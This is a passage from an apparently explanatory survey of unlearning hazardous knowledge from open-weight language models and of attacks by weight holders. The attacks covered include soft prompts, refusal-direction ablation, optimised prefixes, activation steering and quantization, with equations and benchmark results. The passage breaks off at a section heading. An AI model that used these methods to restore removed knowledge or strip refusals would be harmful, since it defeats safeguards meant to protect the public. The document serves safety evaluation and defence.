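# Knowledge removal from open-weight language models against attackers who hold the weights

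## What removal claims and what holders of the weights can do

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Such models let outsiders do research that closed models do not allow. But some of what a model learns from its training text could also help someone do serious harm. Researchers in this field most often discuss the example of biological weapons.

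Developers who want to publish a model without hazardous knowledge can leave the hazardous documents out of the training data. Or they can train on everything and then alter the finished model to remove the specified knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning began as a way to delete particular records in response to privacy law. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied it to whole fields of dual-use science. For a published model, the hard test of either approach is whether it withstands a weight holder, an attacker who has a full copy of the parameters and can change and run the model without oversight.

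### How knowledge gets into the weights

A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, when it is trained on billions or trillions of tokens of text. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program measures how far the prediction was from the token that actually followed (the loss), calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss (the gradient), and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. Training on a sentence that gives the year of an event changes a vast number of weights, and training on other sentences changes the same ones, so there is no separate record of the fact to find and delete later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge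 is hard to remove afterward.

Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, more specific set of texts. Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. It replaces a matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so it needs much less memory.

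Either kind takes far less compute than pretraining, so someone who could not afford to train a model may easily be able to afford to change one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which took 128 high-end processors about five days per model. Their heaviest fine-tuning attack on those models used 305 million tokens and took two processors about 17 hours.

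### What changes when the weights are public

A company that serves a model from its own machines can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues note that filters are separate programs, so anyone who holds the weights can run the model without them. The developer also receives no usage logs and cannot recall the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in this way because it published the weights, and Casper and colleagues put that model's downloads at more than 3 million a month.

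A weight holder can also make unlimited attempts in private. If an attack ruins the model, the attacker loses only the time it took, because they still have the original file, and no provider sees the failure. The average result across a set of attacks is therefore a poor measure of safety here, which depends on the most successful attack.

Attackers can be ranked by access, and those who hold the weights have the most. The weakest attackers can only send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with probabilities attached. Customers of a fine-tuning service come next. They upload examples and get to use a privately altered copy of the model. They can change the weights this way, but the provider still sees their data and controls what output reaches them. Li and colleagues point out that a provider can even run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, just before serving the model.

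A weight holder can do everything the other two can. They can type any prompt a customer can type, and run any training job a provider would run, including on data the provider would reject. They can also do things that have no counterpart in an ordinary prompt-and-answer service:

- follow gradients back to the input and so optimise a soft prompt, made of vectors that need not correspond to any real words;
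- read and alter the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer;
- delete some of the weights, round them off, or average them with another model's.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that testing with prompts alone can only give a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. Nobody can test every prompt, since there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. With an open model, an attacker can also change the weights or activations, which the paper calls "tampering".

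A weight holder can defeat any safeguard that a customer can defeat, and may also defeat safeguards that stop customers. Li and colleagues, however, built their unlearning method for closed models, where the attacker sees only tokens and probabilities. Later tests with full access to the weights go beyond the case they designed it for.

### Three claims about removal

A developer who reports having removed hazardous knowledge could mean any of the following:

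1. The model does not answer by default.
2. The information is not in the weights.
3. Restoring the knowledge costs at least a stated amount.

The first claim is about behaviour. A benchmark run on the published model is enough to support it, and it can be true even if the knowledge is only suppressed, meaning that it is still in the weights but the model does not express it. The claim may be quite useful against an attacker who can only prompt the model, but it is almost useless on its own against someone who holds the weights, because the default behaviour is the first thing they change.

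The usual ideal in the unlearning literature does not clearly go beyond this first claim. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the target as the model that the developer would have had by retraining from scratch without the forget set (the data whose knowledge is to be removed). Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the altered model's output distribution is close to the retrained model's. Actual retraining would meet any standard of removal, but it usually costs too much, and a cheaper method only has to match the outputs. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) objects that a language model can show no trace of the knowledge in its outputs while still storing it where an attacker can retrieve it. The paper argues that the definition should cover the model's internals or an adversary's success.

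Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the second claim a precise form. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. (It is 1948.) Imagine a world in which the right answer was 1949, and the training text said so. The weights after training, $\theta$, would come out different. Now apply the unlearning process $U$ in both worlds. If it has removed the fact, the resulting weights should not differ in any predictable way. They may differ through the randomness of training, but not because of the answer. Writing $Y$ for the answer, treated as a random variable, the condition is

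$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

Learning the right answer to a question with two equally likely answers gives one bit of information. If an attacker can read the right answer out of the weights for nine in ten such questions, the weights must hold at least 0.53 of a bit per question on average, and the claim of removal is false. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the definition covers everything that anyone could in principle extract from the weights. The failure may only mean that nobody has found the right attack. Deeb and Roger say their own test sets a higher bar than earlier ones but cannot certify removal.

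The definition also works only for facts that are practically impossible to guess, such as which of two adjacent years is correct. A model with basic knowledge of history could still rule out the WHO being a million years old after unlearning the organization's age. Much of what worries biosecurity experts is closer to a skill, or to a conclusion that a competent biologist could work out from harmless premises. Deeb and Roger accept that it is hard to assemble the independent facts their method needs for a general capability such as coding. A developer could therefore satisfy the condition for a thousand separate facts and still publish a model that can work out some of them by reasoning.

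A developer cannot truthfully claim that nobody will ever get the knowledge out of the model, because a weight holder can always put it back by fine-tuning on the relevant literature, as they could with a model that never had the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues call relearning through further training "unavoidable", and Casper and colleagues conclude that anti-tampering techniques can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. The third claim is therefore about how much work it takes to restore the knowledge. Tamper-resistant training tries to increase that work by preparing the model for later attacks, and pretraining data filtering tries to do so by never teaching the model the material.

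Researchers measure how much an attack requires in fine-tuning steps, tokens, examples, computation or effort, and these measures do not convert neatly. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so resistance to one is less impressive than it sounds. They are also unsure how much of an obstacle it is for attackers to obtain the training data.

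The effort needed to recover removed knowledge also has to be compared with a baseline. Deeb and Roger observe that the number of steps a model takes to relearn something is not enough to tell whether the information was hidden or gone. The natural comparison is a model that never saw the material. If the unlearned model relearns much faster, some of the knowledge was probably still there.

Each of the three claims offers more than the last to someone worried about an attacker who holds the weights, but the third does not imply the second. In principle, a model could retain a fact that is extremely hard to extract. A model may also have truly lost a fact that an attacker could restore with almost no effort by training on one sentence. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may only require making information hard enough to access, but they still prefer removal as the target because developers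 tend to overestimate how hard access is.

### Four standard unlearning methods

Most methods use two collections of text, the forget set and a retain set, which covers knowledge the model should keep. They train the model with a combined loss that changes its behavior on the forget set while preserving its behavior on the retain set. The methods differ mainly in the part of the loss that applies to the forget set.

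Gradient difference runs training backwards on the forget set and forwards on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Both terms on the right are ordinary prediction losses, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The first term on its own is gradient ascent, which makes the forget text steadily less probable and is meant to roughly undo the learning of it. This loss has no lower bound, because a probability can keep shrinking towards zero, and the updates do not get smaller as it does. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result "catastrophic collapse". Forgetting improves for a short while, then the model's general usefulness drops to zero and it writes gibberish. The retain term helps but does not always prevent this. When Che and colleagues applied gradient difference to Llama-3-8B-Instruct,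 an open model from Meta, its score on a test of conversational fluency fell from 0.78 to 0.13.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' repair. It borrows from a standard way of training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and keeps only the rejected half. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is the average over the forget set of

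$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the start $r$ is 1, the multiplier is 1, and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. As the answer becomes improbable the multiplier goes to zero and the pushing dies away. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the drift towards collapse is exponentially slower. On a benchmark of invented author biographies, their method could forget half the data or more, where earlier ones had trouble with a tenth. It is less comfortable with a broad field: when Łucki and colleagues tried plain NPO on hazardous biology the model still collapsed, and they had to add a retain term. NPO remains a standard point of comparison, as in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026).

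RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, leaves the output probabilities alone and goes after the activations. It comes from Li and colleagues, who first called it CUT and steered activations with vectors computed from contrasting "novice" and "expert" prompts. The form now in use, as Łucki and colleagues set it out, is simpler. Pick a layer, draw a random direction $u$ and fix it, then train so that on forget-set text the activation at every token moves towards $c\,u$, where $c$ is a large constant:

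$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2$$

$M_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ of the model being trained, and $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is that of the original model. Training changes only a few of the lower layers. The later layers then receive noise whenever a hazardous topic comes up, and the model tends to produce gibberish from that point on. This works very well on the default test. Łucki and colleagues measured the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, and found that accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9% (chance is 25%), while accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by one point. But the removal is imprecise, and Li and colleagues found that their early version also removed knowledge of introductory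 virology. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), which builds on RMU, attributes this imprecision to perturbations that ignore which features carry the knowledge.

Representation rerouting also works on activations, but without a fixed target. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a form of "circuit breaking", meant to interrupt a model in the middle of a harmful answer whatever the prompt. For each harmful text, the method compares the activations of the model in training with those of the original model and penalises their cosine similarity until it reaches zero, where the two are at right angles. A second term keeps activations on the retain set close to the original. Training starts with the rerouting term alone and ends with the two terms weighted equally. Zou and colleagues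 found this easier to tune than RMU, which needs the right size of $c$. They train the change as LoRA adapters, so the resulting weights are the original weights plus a low-rank correction, which is some reason to doubt, before any test, that the knowledge has been removed.

Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as methods that aim to remove knowledge, and RMU and its relatives as methods that aim to suppress it. But they also report growing evidence that many of the methods meant to remove knowledge suppress it in practice. A method's design is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone, and only attacks on the resulting model can test whether it is.

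### WMDP-Bio and its faults

Many of these experiments report accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of Li and colleagues. Publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would spread that knowledge, so specialists instead wrote four-choice questions about precursors, neighbouring topics and components. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the set cost more than 200,000 dollars. The released benchmark has 3,668 questions, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), and 1,273 of them are in the biology part. Scoring usually takes the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer, so a model that would refuse in its written response still gets a score.

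Li and colleagues tested whether their public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. They ran two models, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish, and the accuracies were similar to those on the public set. This is decent evidence for the proxy. They also warn that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may lack the reasoning to put the facts together. They think a low score means the model likely lacks the knowledge. That inference holds for an unaltered model, but whether it holds for an unlearned one is in dispute.

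A worse problem with the format is that models can often choose the right answer without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models given only the four options scored between 50% and 55%, about double the chance rate. Memorising the benchmark cannot easily explain this, since one of the three has a stated knowledge cutoff before the benchmark's release. On 405 questions, nearly a third of the total, all three models chose the right answer.

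O'Brien and colleagues responded with two stricter versions. The first drops the 405 guessable questions and keeps the other 868. Their own unfiltered model scored 73.3% on the guessable questions, 43.2% on the rest and 52.8% on the full set. The second, a cloze version, doesn't show the model the answer options. Instead, the researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each answer, corrected for length, and take the most probable. This version has 1,076 questions, because 197 of the originals (those with "all of the above", for instance) make no sense without the list of options.

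Because of these shortcuts, a model with no hazardous knowledge can score well above 25% on the original questions, so a developer could wrongly report that removal had failed. If fine-tuning raises an unlearned model's score from 25% to 45%, the attacker may have recovered biology knowledge, or may only have taught the model to favour long answers. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting scores to fall, but the scores often rose. False documents should not teach correct facts, and the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary made the models better at exploiting the shortcuts.

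Relearning attacks fine-tune an unlearned model to bring the knowledge back. Tests of these attacks on WMDP can mistake new learning for recovery, because several questions draw on the same piece of information and others test a skill rather than a fact. Training on some questions can therefore teach the model the answers to others. Deeb and Roger filtered the benchmark to reduce this overlap before they used it.

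## Attacks on inputs and activations that leave the weights unchanged

If an attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model and it then answers correctly, the fine-tuning may have taught it those answers. Attacks that leave the weights unchanged avoid this ambiguity. If researchers change only the input, or only the activations while the model runs, and nothing they add contains the answers, any knowledge they recover must already have been in the weights. Łucki and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they attacked models that had supposedly lost their knowledge of hazardous biology.

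The condition that nothing added contains the answers is hard to meet, because many of these attacks add vectors of thousands of numbers, which the attacker finds by optimisation and which can hold a lot of information. A correct answer can also be a lucky guess, especially when the attacker gets many tries.

### Soft prompts

A language model first uses a table to replace each token with a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the table has 32,000 rows and each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so each token of ordinary text can only become one of 32,000 vectors. An attacker who holds the weights can skip the table and feed in any vector of that length. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors chosen this way.

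Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, turned this into an attack on unlearned models. They take a question, append one or more free vectors, and choose a target phrase that a cooperative reply might open with, such as "Sure, the answer is". The loss measures how improbable the model finds that phrase after the question and the vectors. They then follow the gradient back to the vectors, with the weights frozen, and repeat the step

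$$e^{t+1} = e^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_e\,\mathcal{L}(F(x\,\Vert\,e^{t}),\,y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the embedded question, $e$ the free vectors, $F$ the model, $y$ the target phrase and $\alpha$ a small step size, and $\Vert$ means "followed by". The sign function keeps only whether each number should go up or down. After each step, the researchers let the model continue past the target phrase and check whether the right answer appears.

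The embedding attack is much faster than searching for real words that produce the same output. It uses gradients to adjust every number in every vector at once. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, so a search over words has to propose swaps and test them. On harmful requests that chat models normally refuse, Schwinn and colleagues needed nine steps on average to get the target phrase, which they report is four orders of magnitude faster than comparable searches over words.

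Their main target was a public version of Llama-2-7B that two researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. On 55 simple questions about the books, the original model scored 34.5% and the unlearned model 3.6%. The best attack raised the score to 30.9%, using one optimised vector for all the questions and decoding answers from the model's intermediate layers as well as its final layer. With the final layer alone, the same attack reached 25.5%. Longer soft prompts did worse, apparently because they overfitted the target phrase.

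This apparent near-complete recovery comes from an uneven comparison. The original model had one try per question, while the attacked model had 100, one after each optimisation step, and a question counted as recovered if any of them contained the answer. When Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from the unlearned model at a high randomness setting, with no soft prompt, they recovered 27.8%. The soft prompt mainly raised the share of correct tries, from 3.6% with plain sampling to 9.7%. The Harry Potter model was also an easy target, since other researchers later got the unlearned information out of it by rewording the questions by hand.

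The second test used TOFU, a benchmark of facts about 200 invented authors, which cannot have been in any model's pretraining data. Schwinn and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on these facts, unlearned 1% of them by gradient ascent or gradient difference, and then attacked the model. The word overlap between its answers and the correct ones rose from 0.28 and 0.26 to between 0.49 and 0.54. Word overlap is a loose measure, since a fluent reply in the right format shares many words with the correct answer even when it gets the fact wrong.

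### Whether the vector supplies the answer

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, optimised soft prompts until the model produced the TOFU answer itself, and counted how many vectors that took. A Llama-2 model trained on the answers needed 2.95 vectors on average. After unlearning with each of seven methods, the average was between 3.06 and 3.40. The plain Llama-2 model, which had not been trained on TOFU, needed 3.07. None of the differences was statistically significant.

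Chen and colleagues then made models produce strings of random characters, which no training text contains. One soft-prompt vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. This is less surprising given that a string of 150 characters drawn from 94 possibilities holds just under 1,000 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up about 65,000. They compare the attack to an extreme form of prompt-tuning, a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute and trains only a soft prompt. The attack's success is not evidence that the weights still hold the knowledge, because it works equally well on a model that never had it.

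Several features of the study by Schwinn and colleagues make it less likely that the soft prompt itself supplied the answers. Their target phrases did not contain the answers, which they checked by hand for the Harry Potter questions. They also ran universal attacks, which optimise one soft prompt for a whole set of questions and so leave less room to tailor it to any one of them. The strongest control is to optimise on some questions and test on others, because the soft prompt then cannot pick up the answers to the test questions. With a quarter of the Harry Potter questions used for optimisation, the attack still recovered the answers to 28.6% of the rest. But the count is again over 100 tries, and the study had no comparison with a model that had not been trained on the books, so it doesn't show how many answers came from guessing.

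*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model with a component, called a sink, that developers can switch off to suppress a particular source. The test searches for the shortest string of real tokens that makes the model reproduce a passage of Harry Potter, then divides the length of the passage by the length of the string. A high ratio suggests memorisation, since a short string cannot contain a long passage. With the sink off, the ratio matched that of a model retrained without the books. This is good evidence against residual knowledge outside the sink, at least for this kind of attack. But if a developer published the weights with the sink included, anyone holding them could switch it back on.

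### Direction ablation

Attackers can also alter the model's activations rather than its input. Direction ablation became known through 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that chat models' refusal of harmful requests depends largely on one direction in the activations, and that deleting this direction stops the model from refusing.

To find a direction, researchers collect activations at one layer under two conditions and average each set. For refusals, the conditions are harmful and harmless prompts. For unlearning, they can be the same text run through the original and the unlearned model. Subtracting one mean from the other gives

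$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{unlearned}} - \bar{h}_{\text{original}}$$

Differences that vary from text to text mostly cancel out in the averages, which leaves the shift that unlearning produces consistently. The researchers scale $r$ to length 1, call it $\hat r$, and replace every activation $h$ at that layer with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

The dot product $h\cdot\hat r$ is the activation's component along the direction $\hat r$. Subtracting $(h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$ from $h$ sets that component to zero and leaves the components orthogonal to $\hat r$ unchanged. An attacker who wants a permanent change can build the same projection into the weight matrices.

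Łucki and colleagues used this on three versions of Zephyr-7B. These were the public RMU model, a model they trained with NPO plus a retain term, and a model given only refusal training by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO, the method from which NPO derives, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. To build the pairs, they had GPT-4 write questions from the WMDP papers. For hazardous questions, the preferred answer was one of 80 stock refusals and the rejected one was the correct answer. For harmless questions, they preferred the correct answer and rejected the refusal. They mixed in ordinary conversation to keep the model useful.

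The DPO model served as the baseline because nobody expects refusal training to remove knowledge. If attacks recover knowledge just as easily from unlearned models, unlearning offers little beyond refusal training. The researchers scored answer letters rather than written replies, so refusals did not affect the results. They used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, to check for damage to general capabilities.

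| Accuracy (%) | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, no attack | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| WMDP-Bio, logit lens (best layer) | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| WMDP-Bio, direction ablation | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| WMDP-Bio, optimised prefix | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| MMLU, no attack | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| MMLU, direction ablation | – | 57.3 | 45.6 | 46.7 |

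For RMU, ablation restored WMDP-Bio accuracy to its original level without lowering MMLU accuracy. RMU's design helps explain this, since it trains activations on hazardous text towards one fixed vector, and the difference of means should be close to that vector. Ablating only at the three layers that RMU had retrained recovered all of the lost accuracy, and ablating at just one of them gave 56.7%.

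Łucki and colleagues computed the directions with help from the original model, which can answer the questions. The attack deletes the same few directions whatever the question, however, so it's hard to see how they could supply the answers to hundreds of different ones. An attacker who has the original model also has no reason to attack the unlearned one, so the researchers tried a version that needs only the unlearned model and contrasts its activations on hazardous and harmless text. This brought RMU up to 54.6%, which is less than with the original model's help but still far above 29.9%.

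The NPO model recovered less, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. They may be right, but NPO also did more general damage before any attack, and ablation lowered the model's MMLU score by another 6.5 points. Ablation raised its WMDP-Bio score from 29.5% to 45.1%, but this rise is hard to interpret because O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can score about 50% on the test without seeing the questions. Ablation could have restored some biology knowledge, or only the model's ability to exploit the test. The same doubt applies to the DPO model's 50.7%, but not to RMU's 64.7%.

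### Reading the layers and searching for words

The logit lens reads a model's intermediate activations without changing them. A model's last step turns its final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the logit lens applies this step to activations from earlier layers. In the original Zephyr, Łucki and colleagues could read correct answers from layer 19. In the RMU model, accuracy stayed close to chance at every layer. The DPO model leaked the most, although the paper gives its best score as 48.2% in the results table and 56% in the text.

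RMU looks like the most thorough of the three methods under the logit lens but the least thorough under ablation, probably because its noise hides the knowledge from the lens until ablation removes the noise. Failing to find knowledge by reading activations without changing them is therefore weak evidence that an unlearning method removed it.

The optimised prefix is a string of real tokens placed before the question. Li and colleagues had reported that greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard search for adversarial strings, did not work against RMU. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to RMU by looking for prefixes that made the unlearned model's activations resemble those of the original, as well as pushing for a cooperative opening to the answer. They put the string before the question because RMU's noise, once triggered, persists through the rest of the text.

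The prefix was optimised on six questions and tested on the whole benchmark, where it raised the RMU model's accuracy by 24 points to 53.9%. That is about 300 extra correct answers, too many for the prefix to have worked by supplying the answers to its six training questions. It could still have helped the model exploit the test's shortcuts, since guessing from the options can reach a similar score. Some prefixes got the model to discuss WMDP questions in conversation, but its replies were often wrong and overconfident, and the best-scoring prefixes did not necessarily restore its ability to converse.

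Another experiment shows how much RMU depends on recognising particular words. Random spelling changes to the questions hardly helped, but when the researchers altered only the words that set off the noise, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. The study's pruning and fine-tuning attacks, which do change the weights, also restored much of what RMU had suppressed.

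### Activation steering

Activation steering adds a vector to the activations, or subtracts one, in order to push the model towards some behaviour. Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, found a way to compute such a vector from the unlearned model alone. They rewrite a question about Harry Potter several times with the telling names replaced by neutral ones. At a given layer, they take the activation on the real question and subtract the average activation on its anonymised versions:

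$$s = h_{\text{real}} - \bar{h}_{\text{anonymised}}$$

The attack adds a multiple of this vector back while the model generates the first token of its answer. The vector is computed from the question and the unlearned model and is not optimised towards any target, so it cannot introduce an answer from any other source.

The soft-prompt attack left open how an attacker who gets one right answer in 100 tries would recognise it. Seyitoğlu and colleagues also studied this problem. They drew 2,000 answers per question and ranked them by how often their keywords came up. They then measured how reliably right answers ranked above wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original Llama-2 scored 0.98, and the model trained to forget Harry Potter scored 0.75. Steering raised the second score to 0.92, so the most common answer was usually a good guess.

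The same attack failed on TOFU and on single facts that the researchers had overwritten with a model-editing method. Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that a model can retrieve facts about Harry Potter through many pathways, some of which steering can restore, whereas it learns an invented author's birthplace from little more than one sentence.

A later attack casts doubt on whether the TOFU failure shows that the knowledge was removed. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on TOFU and then made them unlearn 1% of the authors in it, mainly by using DPO to train the models to say they did not know. To build a steering vector, they took the model from before unlearning, made it unlearn a different set of authors, and recorded how this changed its activations on questions about those authors. Subtracting this change from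 the activations of the first unlearned model recovered about 50% of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma.

The researchers built the vector without using the questions about the forgotten authors, so it could not have contained the answers. Random vectors of the same size gave only small and inconsistent gains. The vector also worked across languages, although it was computed from English questions alone, and the researchers saw the same pattern with gradient ascent and NPO. These results are consistent with unlearning adding a general "don't answer" signal while leaving the facts intact.

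The recovery figures are upper bounds because Xiang and colleagues tuned the intervention's strength on the forgotten questions. The attack also needs the model from before unlearning, which someone who downloads only the unlearned version would not have. The attack is therefore better evidence of what the weights contain than of what someone holding them could easily do.

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested five unlearning methods (gradient ascent, RMU, NPO, DPO and a variant of NPO) on three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare as the subjects to forget. Only gradient ascent kept the steering attack close to chance on all three models. Searches over real tokens succeeded on other models but recovered nothing from Llama-3-8B under any method, so a developer who ran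 only that search on Llama-3 would have concluded that every method worked.

Gradient ascent's good result calls for some caution because the method often breaks models, and a broken model would also resist steering. Only about 27 of roughly 45 unlearned models met the study's standard for both forgetting the subject and keeping other abilities. Gradient ascent also left Llama-3's internal representation of the subject almost unchanged, even though the model's answers had no overlap with the correct ones.

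Peleg and colleagues measured that representation with the same kind of anonymised questions. When a model knows a subject, the difference vectors for separate questions tend to point the same way; otherwise they scatter. The measure separated Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in all ten models they tried. They hope to use it to screen unlearned models without running attacks. For now it is a rough screen at best, because after unlearning its correlations with attack success were only about 0.5 in size, and their sign depended on the attack. More scatter went with less recovery of the knowledge through examples in the prompt but more through steering.

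### Defences against these attacks

Some newer defences work only while the model runs. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of more interpretable features. The method picks out features that are active on hazardous text and, when enough tokens in a prompt activate them, sets them to a large negative value. On 522 WMDP-Bio questions that Gemma-2-2B had answered correctly under every ordering of the options, this reduced accuracy to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU. The method may well be useful to a company that serves a model from its own machines. It does not protect a published model, because the weights are unchanged and anyone who holds them can leave out the extra step.

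*Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, makes the same objection to steering as a form of unlearning. It proposes training the weights instead. During training, the method adds the average activation for a person the model should forget to the activations for people it should remember, and updates the model so that the resulting activations no longer leak personal data.

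Training against perturbations usually takes a min-max form:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta,\delta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The inner step searches for the perturbation $\delta$, up to size $\epsilon$, that best restores the forgotten knowledge. The outer step changes the weights $\theta$ so that even this perturbation fails. Earlier work perturbed embeddings or internal activations. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) instead perturbs the weights to defend against fine-tuning attacks, and reports that this also makes unlearned models more robust to adversarial prompts. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) combines the two approaches by training for smoothness in both activations and weights.

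*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes unlearning as an accidental backdoor, in which the model learns to react to certain tokens as triggers but keeps the knowledge associated with them. This fits what Łucki and colleagues saw in RMU. The paper proposes treating the retain half of training as a defence against the backdoor and adding random perturbations.

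All the min-max methods train against perturbations up to a chosen size, but an attacker who holds the weights can exceed that size. Schwinn and colleagues put no bound on their vectors. They also note that nearly a decade of work has only slightly improved the robustness of neural networks in general to continuous attacks.

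## Quantization, pruning and merging of unlearned models

People who download a model often change its weights for reasons unrelated to attacking it. They round the weights to fit the model on a smaller machine (quantization), set some of them to zero (pruning), or combine the weights of several models (merging). None of these operations trains the model on new text. Rounding is an especially clean test of whether knowledge was removed, because the rounding rule contains no facts about any subject. Pruning and merging results need more careful interpretation, because the attacker chooses which weights to delete or which model to merge with.

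### How rounding can undo an edit

Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Rounding them to 4 bits shrinks a model of 7 billion parameters from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5. The simplest method divides the range of the weights into $2^N$ equal buckets, where $N$ is the number of bits, and gives every weight in a bucket the same value. The width of a bucket is

$$\Delta=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^{N}}$$

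Suppose the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and unlearning moves each of them by 0.0005. At 4 bits there are 16 buckets, each 0.0125 wide. A weight changes bucket only if it started within 0.0005 of the edge it is moving towards. For a weight at a random position in its bucket, the chance of that is 0.0005/0.0125, or 4%, so after rounding, 96% of the weights have exactly the value they would have had without unlearning. At 8 bits there are 256 buckets, each about 0.00078 wide, and the chance of changing bucket is 64%.

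The other 4% of the weights jump by a whole bucket, which is 25 times the original change, so the average shift across many weights stays about the same. The arithmetic makes it plausible that rounding restores the removed knowledge, but only experiments can show that it does.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that unlearning in practice is vulnerable to quantization because it changes the weights so little. Researchers use low learning rates to avoid badly damaging the model. These rates are at most $10^{-5}$ in three standard benchmarks, compared with $3\times10^{-4}$ for training Llama-3-8B. The retain term in the unlearning loss also discourages large changes.

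Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured how much unlearning with gradient difference changed the weights of a Llama-2-7B model. The average weight changed by 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change. When they rounded each weight matrix to 4 bits, 99.94% of the weights were in the same bucket as before unlearning.

### What came back at 4 bits

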